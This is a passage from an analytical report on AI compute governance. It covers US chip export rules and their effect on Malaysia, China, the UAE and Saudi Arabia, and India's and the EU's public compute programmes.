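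A middle-tier company had to apply country by country. Its allowance in each country would have risen from 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these figures to stay about a year behind the cluster size it expected frontier training to need. Four government departments would review each application, and according to CSIS, applicants would also have to show they were cutting their dependence on Chinese suppliers. A government could double its national cap by giving Washington satisfactory security assurances.

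### Protests and retreat

The American cloud company Oracle objected first and loudest. It planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 per cent limit, and one of its executive vice presidents published three posts on the rule between December 2024 and February 2025. Malaysia stood to lose the most, according to CSIS. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of it suited to the latest AI chips. By comparison, 50,000 H100s and their cooling draw only about 70 megawatts.

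CSIS expected resentment to outlast the first complaints. Middle-tier governments could see that the United States meant to keep them a generation behind and could use its controls on China against them too. CSIS thought some might together build a modest AI industry that did not depend on American goodwill, and might also turn to open-weight models, which the rule exempted and in which China was strong.

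Nobody found out whether this was right, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS promised a replacement, which took 18 months. The reversal was a relief to middle-tier countries but also a warning that American rules could change quickly, since one administration had imposed the caps in its last week and the next had dropped them within four months.

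The old text stayed in the regulations, and lawyers disagreed about which parts still applied, including whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Singapore still needed a licence to buy chips. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Renting chips remained a simpler option.

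### Renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS had advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could therefore lawfully use one remotely in Malaysia. CSIS reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity there by 2027.

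BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, ends this for large customers. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips when the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s or, using CSIS's conversion, around 200 GB300s. At full speed, 758 H100s would need five months to perform 10²⁵ operations, the European Union's training threshold, and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. The rule's threshold is therefore low enough to stop frontier training on rented chips, and it also covers many companies that only want to run finished models.

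Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across "linked" data centres, meaning sites whose networks let them share work. Operators therefore cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between these sites. The rule also applies after chips are delivered, so an operator that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents more than the limit to Chinese customers. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. BIS will consider applications case by case.

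The rule's exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user, will be hard to police. BIS exempted these systems because it does not see them as the same kind of threat, and ByteDance could presumably use the exemption for much of its business. But the same chips can also train language models. An outsider can tell the two uses apart only by checking the workload, and engineers have not yet proved that such checks work against an uncooperative operator.

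A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. A sale does not need a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. The rule also restored older licence requirements for other groups of countries, including the Gulf states.

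| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Rule of 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Everywhere, with exceptions | China and other restricted countries, plus five named for diversion risk |
| National cap | About 50,000 H100s per middle-tier country to 2027 | None |
| Favoured operators | American and allied | American only, in the five countries |
| Renting compute to Chinese companies | Top-tier buyers had to promise not to rent out enough to train a frontier model | Licence above about 758 H100s |
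| Weights of the most advanced private models | Licence to send abroad | No control |
| Enforcement | None | In force |

In the same document, BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the caps and the control on model weights. It kept the provision that extends American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips to sales anywhere in the world.

The timing suggests more than one motive. Washington released the rule on 16 November as President Trump set off for talks with President Xi in Shenzhen, and Trump often takes action against Chinese technology before such meetings, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters also wrote that the Commerce Department was under pressure after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. The department did not write the rule itself; BIS (2026) stated that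 the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

### What the American exclusion means for domestic ownership

An American company and a Malaysian company might each want to install 10,000 advanced chips on neighbouring plots in Johor, the Malaysian state where much of the country's data centre industry is located. The American company can take delivery as soon as its supplier has completed the paperwork, while the Malaysian company must wait for a decision from the US government, which may attach conditions or refuse. The rules treat the two companies differently even though the chips and the country are the same and a smuggler could in principle steal from either site.

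BIS makes the distinction because it can inspect and punish an American parent company far more easily than a non-American one. But this makes foreign ownership the quickest way to get compute built in Malaysia. That matters little if the government mainly wants construction work and tax revenue. If it wants a domestic operator, so that no foreign company can shut out its ministries, it now needs foreign permission for the purchase meant to make it less dependent.

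Allied operators are also worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a Japanese or French cloud company apply for the same worldwide authorisation as an American one. Under the November rule, it needs a licence in the five countries, just as a local company does. The five governments can no longer easily spread their dependence over several partners, as Tanner and colleagues recommend, because the main alternatives to an American operator face the same licensing delay.

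The new rule has no cap, so a Malaysian company that wins BIS's approval could build a larger cluster than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed. But the new rule is less predictable, because the Diffusion Rule published its allowances three years ahead and companies could plan around them.

### How Malaysia responded

On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data centre operators should follow the new restrictions (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia's data centre sector had attracted nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021. His ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). It also asked Washington to explain how licensing would work and what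 the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

Two weeks later Johari told parliament that Malaysia could not enforce the rule properly because it did not know who was importing the chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Malaysia has asked Washington for the companies' names. BIS has warned that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. Malaysia could therefore be penalized for failing to police buyers whom American sellers can identify but its own officials cannot. Sharing the names would be a small burden for the United States and would give Malaysia the beginnings of a chip register.

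On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said his government would let Washington require that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept similar conditions on companies from China or anywhere else, The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported. Anwar compared the American condition to a Saudi oil investor asking for Malaysian output to be refined in Saudi Arabia.

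His remarks concerned chip factories, although he also voiced concern about the data centre rule. They assume that an investor's home government may set terms for its own companies and that Malaysia decides for the rest. The November rule does not fit that principle because it applies to any advanced chip made with American technology. It therefore binds a Malaysian company that buys such a chip from a Taiwanese server maker and rents it to a customer in Shanghai.

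### China's drive for its own chips

The export controls have always relied on the assumption that China could not quickly replace what it lost. In early 2025 CSIS judged Huawei to be at least one or two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei's output then doubled every year relative to Nvidia's, it would need almost five years to catch up.

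Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to close that gap sooner. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, cites Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China as a sign of how hard it is to hold Chinese companies back. The argument about motive is persuasive, because a Chinese AI company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to use slower domestic ones. In April 2025, Washington banned even the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules.

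But China was trying to build up its chip industry well before BIS restricted AI chips in 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made semiconductors an industrial policy priority in 2015. Besides finished chips, the controls covered the machines that make advanced chips from October 2022 and high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, from December 2024. They therefore gave Chinese manufacturers more customers but made it harder to supply them. Huawei's output in 2026 suggests that the second effect has been stronger so far, though nobody can observe how many chips China would have made without the controls.

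In 2026 the United States loosened some chip export controls and tightened others. In January BIS stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export chips below 21,000 TPP to China and began reviewing applications case by case. BIS defended the change as a way to secure the benefits of American leadership in AI. These chips include Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory. Selling them to China would take customers from Huawei. The November rule limits renting chips abroad, which sends customers back to Huawei, and also makes it harder for designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made by foreign factories.

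### Do the rules make AI safer?

The Diffusion Rule mainly aimed to stop diversion and keep the United States ahead, but BIS also gave AI safety reasons for it. BIS warned that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons. It argued that slowing the spread of the largest clusters and most advanced weights would give governments time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards. Operators with worldwide authorisation would also have had to meet 19 requirements, which according to CSIS included protecting model weights and telling the authorities when they trained an advanced model. If BIS had enforced these requirements, they would have partly implemented the reporting and training thresholds that compute governance researchers propose.

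Little of this survives in the November rule, which is meant to stop companies from arms-embargoed countries from training or running models that could support military and intelligence work. Data centres have to find out who their customers are and who owns those customers, but not whether a model has passed any safety test. An American company can train any model in Johor on as many chips as it can buy, while a Chinese laboratory with excellent safety practices needs a licence for more than 758 H100s. Because the rule sorts users by nationality, it reduces danger only to the extent that nationality predicts danger.

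The best safety argument for the controls is that, by delaying Chinese developers, they let American ones slow down without being overtaken. Lifland objected to a domestic slowdown on the grounds that the lead is too short. But neither rule requires American developers to use the extra time for safety, and they might equally use it to build stronger models. The January decision on H200s also weakens the argument, since a government that put delay first would have little reason to consider selling China such chips.

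The Cairo Review essay goes further and argues that the controls have made the world less safe. It says compute governance began as a way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it, but by 2022 had become almost entirely a way to contain China. It also argues that no international safety regime can work without China, and that a government that believes its rival is about to win may be tempted to attack data centres or move against Taiwan. These last two points are serious, but the essay's evidence that the controls failed is weaker. The Chinese developer DeepSeek impressed the industry in early 2025 and showed that Chinese companies could still build strong models, but not how much better those models would have been with more chips. The controls also haven't ended contact between the two governments, since Trump went to meet Xi as the new rule came out.

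In a separate case in June 2026, the Commerce Department came closer to controlling models directly. On 12 June it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers abroad lost access to both models for 19 days. The Diffusion Rule, despite its caps, had deliberately left the use of models over a network unrestricted.

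A safety regulator might pull a model from the market, but it would normally publish the standard the model had failed and let the developer show that the model now met it. Export law mainly determines who may receive a product, and it has no safety test for models. A foreign government with its own data centre full of licensed chips would still have lost both models, because Anthropic keeps the weights.

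## AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Diffusion Rule would have put the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in its middle tier, with an allocation of about 50,000 H100 chips each. Both governments negotiated directly with Washington instead, and in November 2025 Washington allowed one company in each country to buy more than twice that much computing power. The two states offered money, land and electricity, and accepted conditions, only some of them public, on who may use the chips.

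### Microsoft and G42

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42, the company that leads the country's AI programme. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The two companies also signed what Microsoft calls a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drew up in close consultation with the American and UAE governments. They agreed to follow American and international law on trade, security and responsible AI.

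Despite its title, the agreement is between two companies, Microsoft and G42. If G42 broke it, the US government would presumably have had to act through Microsoft, which had a commercial reason to keep the relationship going. The companies also negotiated the safeguards in private. Michael McCaul, then the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Congress had not received a comprehensive briefing and said he feared Chinese espionage (Reuters, *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad*, 2024).

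At least one licence condition became public through leaks. In December 2024 the US government approved the export of advanced chips to a site that Microsoft runs in the UAE. According to two people familiar with the deal, cited in Axios' *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (2024), Microsoft had to keep out personnel from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, and anyone on the Entity List, the American government's list of restricted foreign companies and people. An operator can enforce this condition by controlling who enters the site, but the condition doesn't restrict customers who rent the same chips over a network.

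Microsoft accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia chips in the UAE under the Biden administration, according to Middle East Eye. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 the company won licences for the equivalent of more than 60,000 more, including GB300s, under safeguards it called "stringent". Microsoft counts both in equivalents of the A100, an older and slower Nvidia chip, so they amount to roughly 6,800 and 19,000 H100s. In Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access*, Microsoft president Brad Smith said that meeting the security conditions laid the groundwork for the Emirati AI company G42 to get such chips itself.

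### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the American and Emirati governments announced a 5-gigawatt data centre campus covering 10 square miles in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department stated that the computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

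The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a comparable OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that ratio, the full Abu Dhabi campus could hold about 2.5 million chips of the same generation.

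In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Washington considered letting the country import 500,000 or more advanced chips a year. Middle East Eye reported that American companies would run 400,000 of them and G42 would receive 100,000. If all 500,000 were GB300s, one year's imports would have about as much computing power as 1.9 million H100s.

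For months after the announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued no licences. G42 got its own approval in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 132,000 H100s. Running at full speed, one company's chips could reach the Diffusion Rule's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations in nine days.

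Construction has kept roughly to schedule. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developers had completed two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by 8 December 2026. G42's subsidiary Khazna announced the completion, which the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) described as a construction milestone. Reuters reported in September that this first capacity was due online before the end of the year, but the buildings need working chips first. Until that capacity opens, Microsoft's chips are the best-documented advanced compute in the country.

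### Humain

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain in May 2025. The company builds data centres, develops an Arabic language model called Allam and sells AI products. Its partners include Nvidia, AMD, Amazon's cloud business and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and it is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

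Humain's announced plans far exceed its approvals. In November 2025 it said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Musk announced a 500-megawatt data centre with the company. The licence issued hours later covered about 6 per cent of the planned purchase. Humain also plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

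Some of this capacity now exists. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that, by the end of August 2026, systems in Saudi Arabia built on AMD's MI355X chips were serving customers there and abroad. In October Humain and Nvidia announced a further 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts (1.4 per cent of the planned 6 gigawatts), starting in the last quarter of 2026, with larger deployments from mid-2027.

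Much of the new capacity is for foreign customers. An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's plan, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, is the first customer for Humain's planned campus at Neom, the new city Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Humain is in effect exporting computing services, as energy-rich states hoped to do.

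### The UAE's exemption from licences

In July 2026 the UAE obtained much better US export terms than Saudi Arabia. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), effective on 10 July, moved the UAE into a group made up mainly of NATO members and other close US allies. According to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), the UAE is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which supplier states coordinate their controls on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia and Israel are not in the group.

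The rule lets three kinds of recipient in the UAE receive advanced chips without a licence. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) explains that the first is government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The second is a named list of American companies and their subsidiaries, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The third is G42 and its subsidiary Core42, which must "become U.S. companies" by 10 April 2027 to stay eligible. Steptoe, another law firm, says their approval expires on 6 April unless BIS issues a further notice.

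BIS's stated reasons for upgrading the UAE's export control status have little to do with AI. It cited the UAE's help against Iran, its role during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its commitments to protect American technology from diversion, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

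### The terms side by side

| Term | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Main local party | G42, under Sheikh Tahnoun's control | Humain, which the Public Investment Fund owns |
| Operator | G42 with American companies; Microsoft and others at their own sites | Humain, with partners on some projects |
| Customers | Campus reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers; 80 per cent of imported chips planned for American-run sites | No published split; an American customer takes 50 of the 84 megawatts announced in October 2026 |
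| Licences | None for the government, G42, Core42 and listed American companies | Needed |
| Security and reporting | Checks on customers' identity; other requirements unpublished | "Rigorous" requirements, unpublished |
| China | Promise to cut AI ties; American limits on sales and large rentals to Chinese companies | The same American limits |
| Breach | Loss of approval and of future chips; other penalties unpublished | Loss of licences and of future chips; other penalties unpublished |

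The November 2025 approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), which strongly favours the exports, raised the idea of publishing them as a step towards a clear roadmap for the region. By contrast, when the United States agrees to supply a country with nuclear reactors, Congress receives the text of the agreement.

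Neither government has published a schedule of penalties. American export law allows the United States to impose fines and cut off supplies, but a cut-off could take years to affect a data centre that is already full of chips, because nobody can switch them off remotely.

### What the two states control

Both states gained data centres on their territory. They also own much of the infrastructure through G42 and Humain, and earn money from foreign customers.

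The UAE's government gained more than that in July, since its ministries and armed forces can now buy advanced chips in their own name without asking Washington for approval each time. This is the strongest form of compute sovereignty in either deal, because the state can own and operate the machines. BIS can still withdraw the exemption by changing its rule, just as it replaced the Diffusion Rule.

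G42, the UAE's national AI company, is in a more unusual position because it must become an American company to meet the terms of its approval and keep its chips. Sheikh Tahnoun might still control it, but it would answer more directly to American law, including American demands for data. Malaysian operators have to wait for licences under the November rule because they are not American. The US government has spared G42 that wait on the condition that it becomes American. An ordinary supplier could not demand this of a customer that could buy elsewhere.

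Neither state has much control over frontier models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished Stargate cluster could connect every Emirati government agency to the world's most advanced AI models. American companies own most of those models and can withdraw them. G42 and Humain could train their own, and 35,000 GB300s are enough to attempt it, but most of the planned capacity is for other companies' work.

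In 2024 G42 wanted 10 to 100 times more data centre capacity than its agreement with Microsoft provided, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*. Emirati officials told CSIS that they accepted the security case for export controls but resented how Washington applied them and how it classified their country. They have since got most of what they wanted on both points, mainly in exchange for investment and for distancing themselves from China.

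### What Washington and a safety regulator can see

Under the reported split, American companies would run about four fifths of the chips, and the US government can compel those companies to report who uses the chips. American officials would therefore have nearly as much access to information about these sites as about data centres in the United States.

US officials see less of the chips that go to G42 and the Emirati government. Until July 2026, officials could examine the buyer and attach conditions each time they received a licence application. These reviews caused arguments, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers, and a former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new regime leaves no room for debate within the administration. The exemption for the armed forces reduces oversight the most, because a military buyer is the least likely to let a foreign government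 see what it computes.

Congress may restore some of the lost information. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and others pressed for the Chip Security Act and related bills after Jensen Huang left as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026. The act's location checks would show whether the Gulf chips were still in the Gulf without relying on the operator's word. Sam Winter-Levy, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, expects Nvidia to focus more on compliance and on checking how buyers use its chips.

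A safety regulator would get much less from either deal than the Commerce Department does. The published conditions cover diversion, cybersecurity and the identity of customers. The unpublished ones may include a duty to report large training runs, but outsiders cannot tell. An American regulator with new legal powers could reach the American operators, and G42 as well if it becomes American. An international agency like the one Belfield proposes would start with no information, because the information goes only to the US government, under confidential terms. To see any of it, the agency would need the consent of the host, the operator and Washington.

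The clearest way to improve this would be to write a training threshold into the next round of approvals. G42's approval expires in April 2027, which gives Washington an opportunity to add one and G42 a strong reason to agree.

### Two readings of the deals

Supporters think the deals add to American power. The Middle East Institute describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" that the side with more total computing power will win, and regards the Gulf as the main place to add capacity under American influence. On this view, an Emirati campus full of Nvidia chips and American cloud companies ties the country to American technology for many years. Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the institute, told Hancock that the deals would survive Huang's exit because they rest on agreements between governments.

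Huawei could not have filled the UAE's order, which weakens another of the supporters' arguments, that a refusal would have sent the UAE to China. CSIS found that China was pressing to strengthen its technological influence in the region. But in mid-2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, said that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to CEPA, a think tank. That is less than half the number Washington was considering for the UAE alone, and Chinese buyers wanted more than Huawei could supply. The UAE had no comparable alternative supplier, so Washington could have asked for stricter terms, or at least public ones.

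Critics say the data centres give a strategic asset to autocracies with close ties to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the countries that host AI infrastructure will shape who controls the technology. They add that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so an AI race led by such governments carries a greater risk of catastrophic accidents. The argument about hidden failures applies better to chips that a Gulf government operates itself than to the American-run sites, where the operator would know about an accident and could report it to the United States.

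Location still matters at American-run sites because the host's security services can enter the building. Seized chips would lose value as they aged, but model weights are files, and a state that copied them would keep the model for good. The more frontier models companies run in the Gulf, the more the safety of those models depends on the host's loyalty and competence.

Critics also question the administration's motives. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that the Emirati royal behind both G42 and the state-backed investment firm MGX had secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX also used that company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The July rule commits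 BIS to "favorably review" applications for chips going to MGX. The threat to cut off G42 is less believable if the president's family profits from its owner, though these ties do not prove that any chip has reached China.

The two readings disagree mainly about how long the present arrangement will last. The deals give Washington real oversight as long as American companies operate most of the chips and Washington wants to police them. If either condition changes, the buildings and chips will still be in the Gulf. Elly Rostoum of CEPA compares decisions to allocate chips on this scale to basing rights or nuclear cooperation agreements, and the comparison with bases fits the Gulf well. A base gives a foreign power great influence as long as the host wants the base there, and it can also make the host a target.

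### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map of its purported location. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

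The UAE began to rethink the campus soon afterwards. Four of Reuters' anonymous sources said the 5 gigawatts would probably be spread across several sites instead of one. The first gigawatt would go ahead in Abu Dhabi with added protection. Officials were considering underground buildings, air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains in the north of the country. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to completion. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

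Investors have not left. Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September that work on the Abu Dhabi campus and Humain's projects was continuing, after the Emirati developers had taken steps to protect workers at the height of the war. But the Gulf had long marketed itself as a safe haven, and its main commercial advantage is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre in the UAE takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. In their financial model of ten countries, these two are the most attractive places to build, but the UAE would fall to fourth if the war delayed projects there by a year and a half. They call their conclusions tentative because much of the data they would need is private.

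Dispersing the campus across smaller sites would also leave it better suited to running finished models than to training the largest ones, which a safety regulator might welcome. But inspectors would have more places to visit, and satellite images, which Epoch AI relies on to find undeclared capacity, show little of a data centre inside a mountain.

The strikes also make it harder to persuade governments to accept chip registers. Stargate UAE's location was not publicly known until Iran published its map, and a leaked register of chip locations would reveal many more sites to an attacker. A host government can now refuse to declare its sites on grounds of physical safety, and an international agency seeking that information would have to show that it could keep the list secret.

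## National computing programmes in India and the European Union

India and the European Union (EU) both spend public money on domestic AI compute and depend on American chips. Neither is a rival of the United States, as China is, or had to negotiate for each large shipment of chips, as the Gulf states did. India mainly buys cheap computing time for its start-ups and researchers. The EU wants private consortia to build data centres large enough to train frontier models.

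### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion over five years, about $1.25 billion at the time. The mission first planned to offer 10,000 GPUs. By March 2026 its pool had 38,231, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

Private companies such as Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta own these chips. They bid to supply GPU time, and the government subsidises users' bills. After three rounds, the average lowest bid was nearly ₹115 per GPU-hour, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The usual 40 per cent subsidy brings that down to ₹69, close to the ₹65 (about 70 US cents) the government advertises. Companies training foundation models, the large general models that others adapt, pay nothing,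 according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. By the time the ministry had allocated 34,000 GPUs, it had paid about ₹1.1 billion in subsidies, roughly 1 per cent of the mission's budget.

Start-ups, small firms, universities and government bodies apply through an online portal, and officials look more closely at large requests. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 came from government entities and 46 from start-ups and small firms. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, worries that first-come-first-served allocation would favour institutions practised at writing proposals. He also thinks many of the GPUs are better suited to running finished models than to training frontier ones. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, objects to a seven-day limit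 on leases, which can interrupt companies while they are adapting a model.

By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, enough to occupy the whole pool for only ten days, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government listed its 20 foundation-model projects separately, so their hours may not be included in that total, but demand is still weak. "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," a senior official told Business Standard in October. The government is therefore likely to encourage suppliers to sell capacity worldwide. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will buy five years of computing time in advance to guarantee suppliers a customer.

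American export rules would affect these suppliers more if they sold abroad. India is not among the five countries that BIS singled out for diversion risk, but an Indian supplier that rents more than about 758 H100s to Chinese customers would still need an American licence for its next delivery. Companies in a programme meant to reduce dependence on foreigners would have to screen customers under American rules to sell their spare capacity abroad.

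The government has also ordered a system of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) for its own data centre in Delhi. That equals roughly 1,100 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic. The state would have far more control over this system than over the private pool, but the system is very small.

### Nayara Energy and the fear of a cut-off

Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery in the Indian state of Gujarat, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara as part of its measures against Russian oil. Within days Microsoft suspended the company's email and messaging services, although neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services a couple of days later.

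Microsoft, an American company, had applied a European rule to Nayara, an Indian refiner, and no Indian authority had any part in the decision. Microsoft suspended office software, but a provider of AI models or rented chips could suspend an account just as quickly. Storing Nayara's data in India would not have helped, because Microsoft would still have operated the service.

The IndiaAI pool partly addresses this weakness, because its suppliers are mostly Indian companies that are subject to Indian courts. But it would have done little for Nayara, since the cheap computing time goes mainly to start-ups, researchers and public bodies. It also leaves India dependent on foreign suppliers for chips. According to the government's Digital India website, GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country". Meanwhile, Google is building an AI hub in Visakhapatnam for $15 billion, about twelve times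 the mission's whole budget. If other American companies follow, India will have far more compute on its territory, but Indian operators will run a smaller share of it.

### India's case at the AI Impact Summit

In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB, argued that access to computing power, data and models increasingly determines who can innovate, compete and govern. According to the paper, India hosts nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but only 3 per cent of data centre capacity. A working group that India chaired with Egypt and Kenya sought to make AI resources affordable as "global public goods" and to help countries build infrastructure together.

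*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) explains that economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Compute meets neither condition, because a supplier can refuse to sell chips and a chip busy with one job is not available for another. Nagar and Eaves call compute an input to public goods such as scientific research, a claim that is easier to defend and still justifies a subsidy.

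Regulators value suppliers' power to withhold chips. The Indian government wants to reduce that power over poorer countries, and its paper does not discuss tracking or limiting compute. The two aims are compatible if wider access to compute comes with conditions, but the working group's published objectives included no such conditions.

### Europe's AI factories and gigafactories

The EU already runs public supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers use the machines free of charge, and companies can use them if they agree to publish their results. In late 2024 EuroHPC began adding "AI factories", which combine AI-ready supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry. There are now 19, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026), and the most powerful has 25,000 advanced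 processors.

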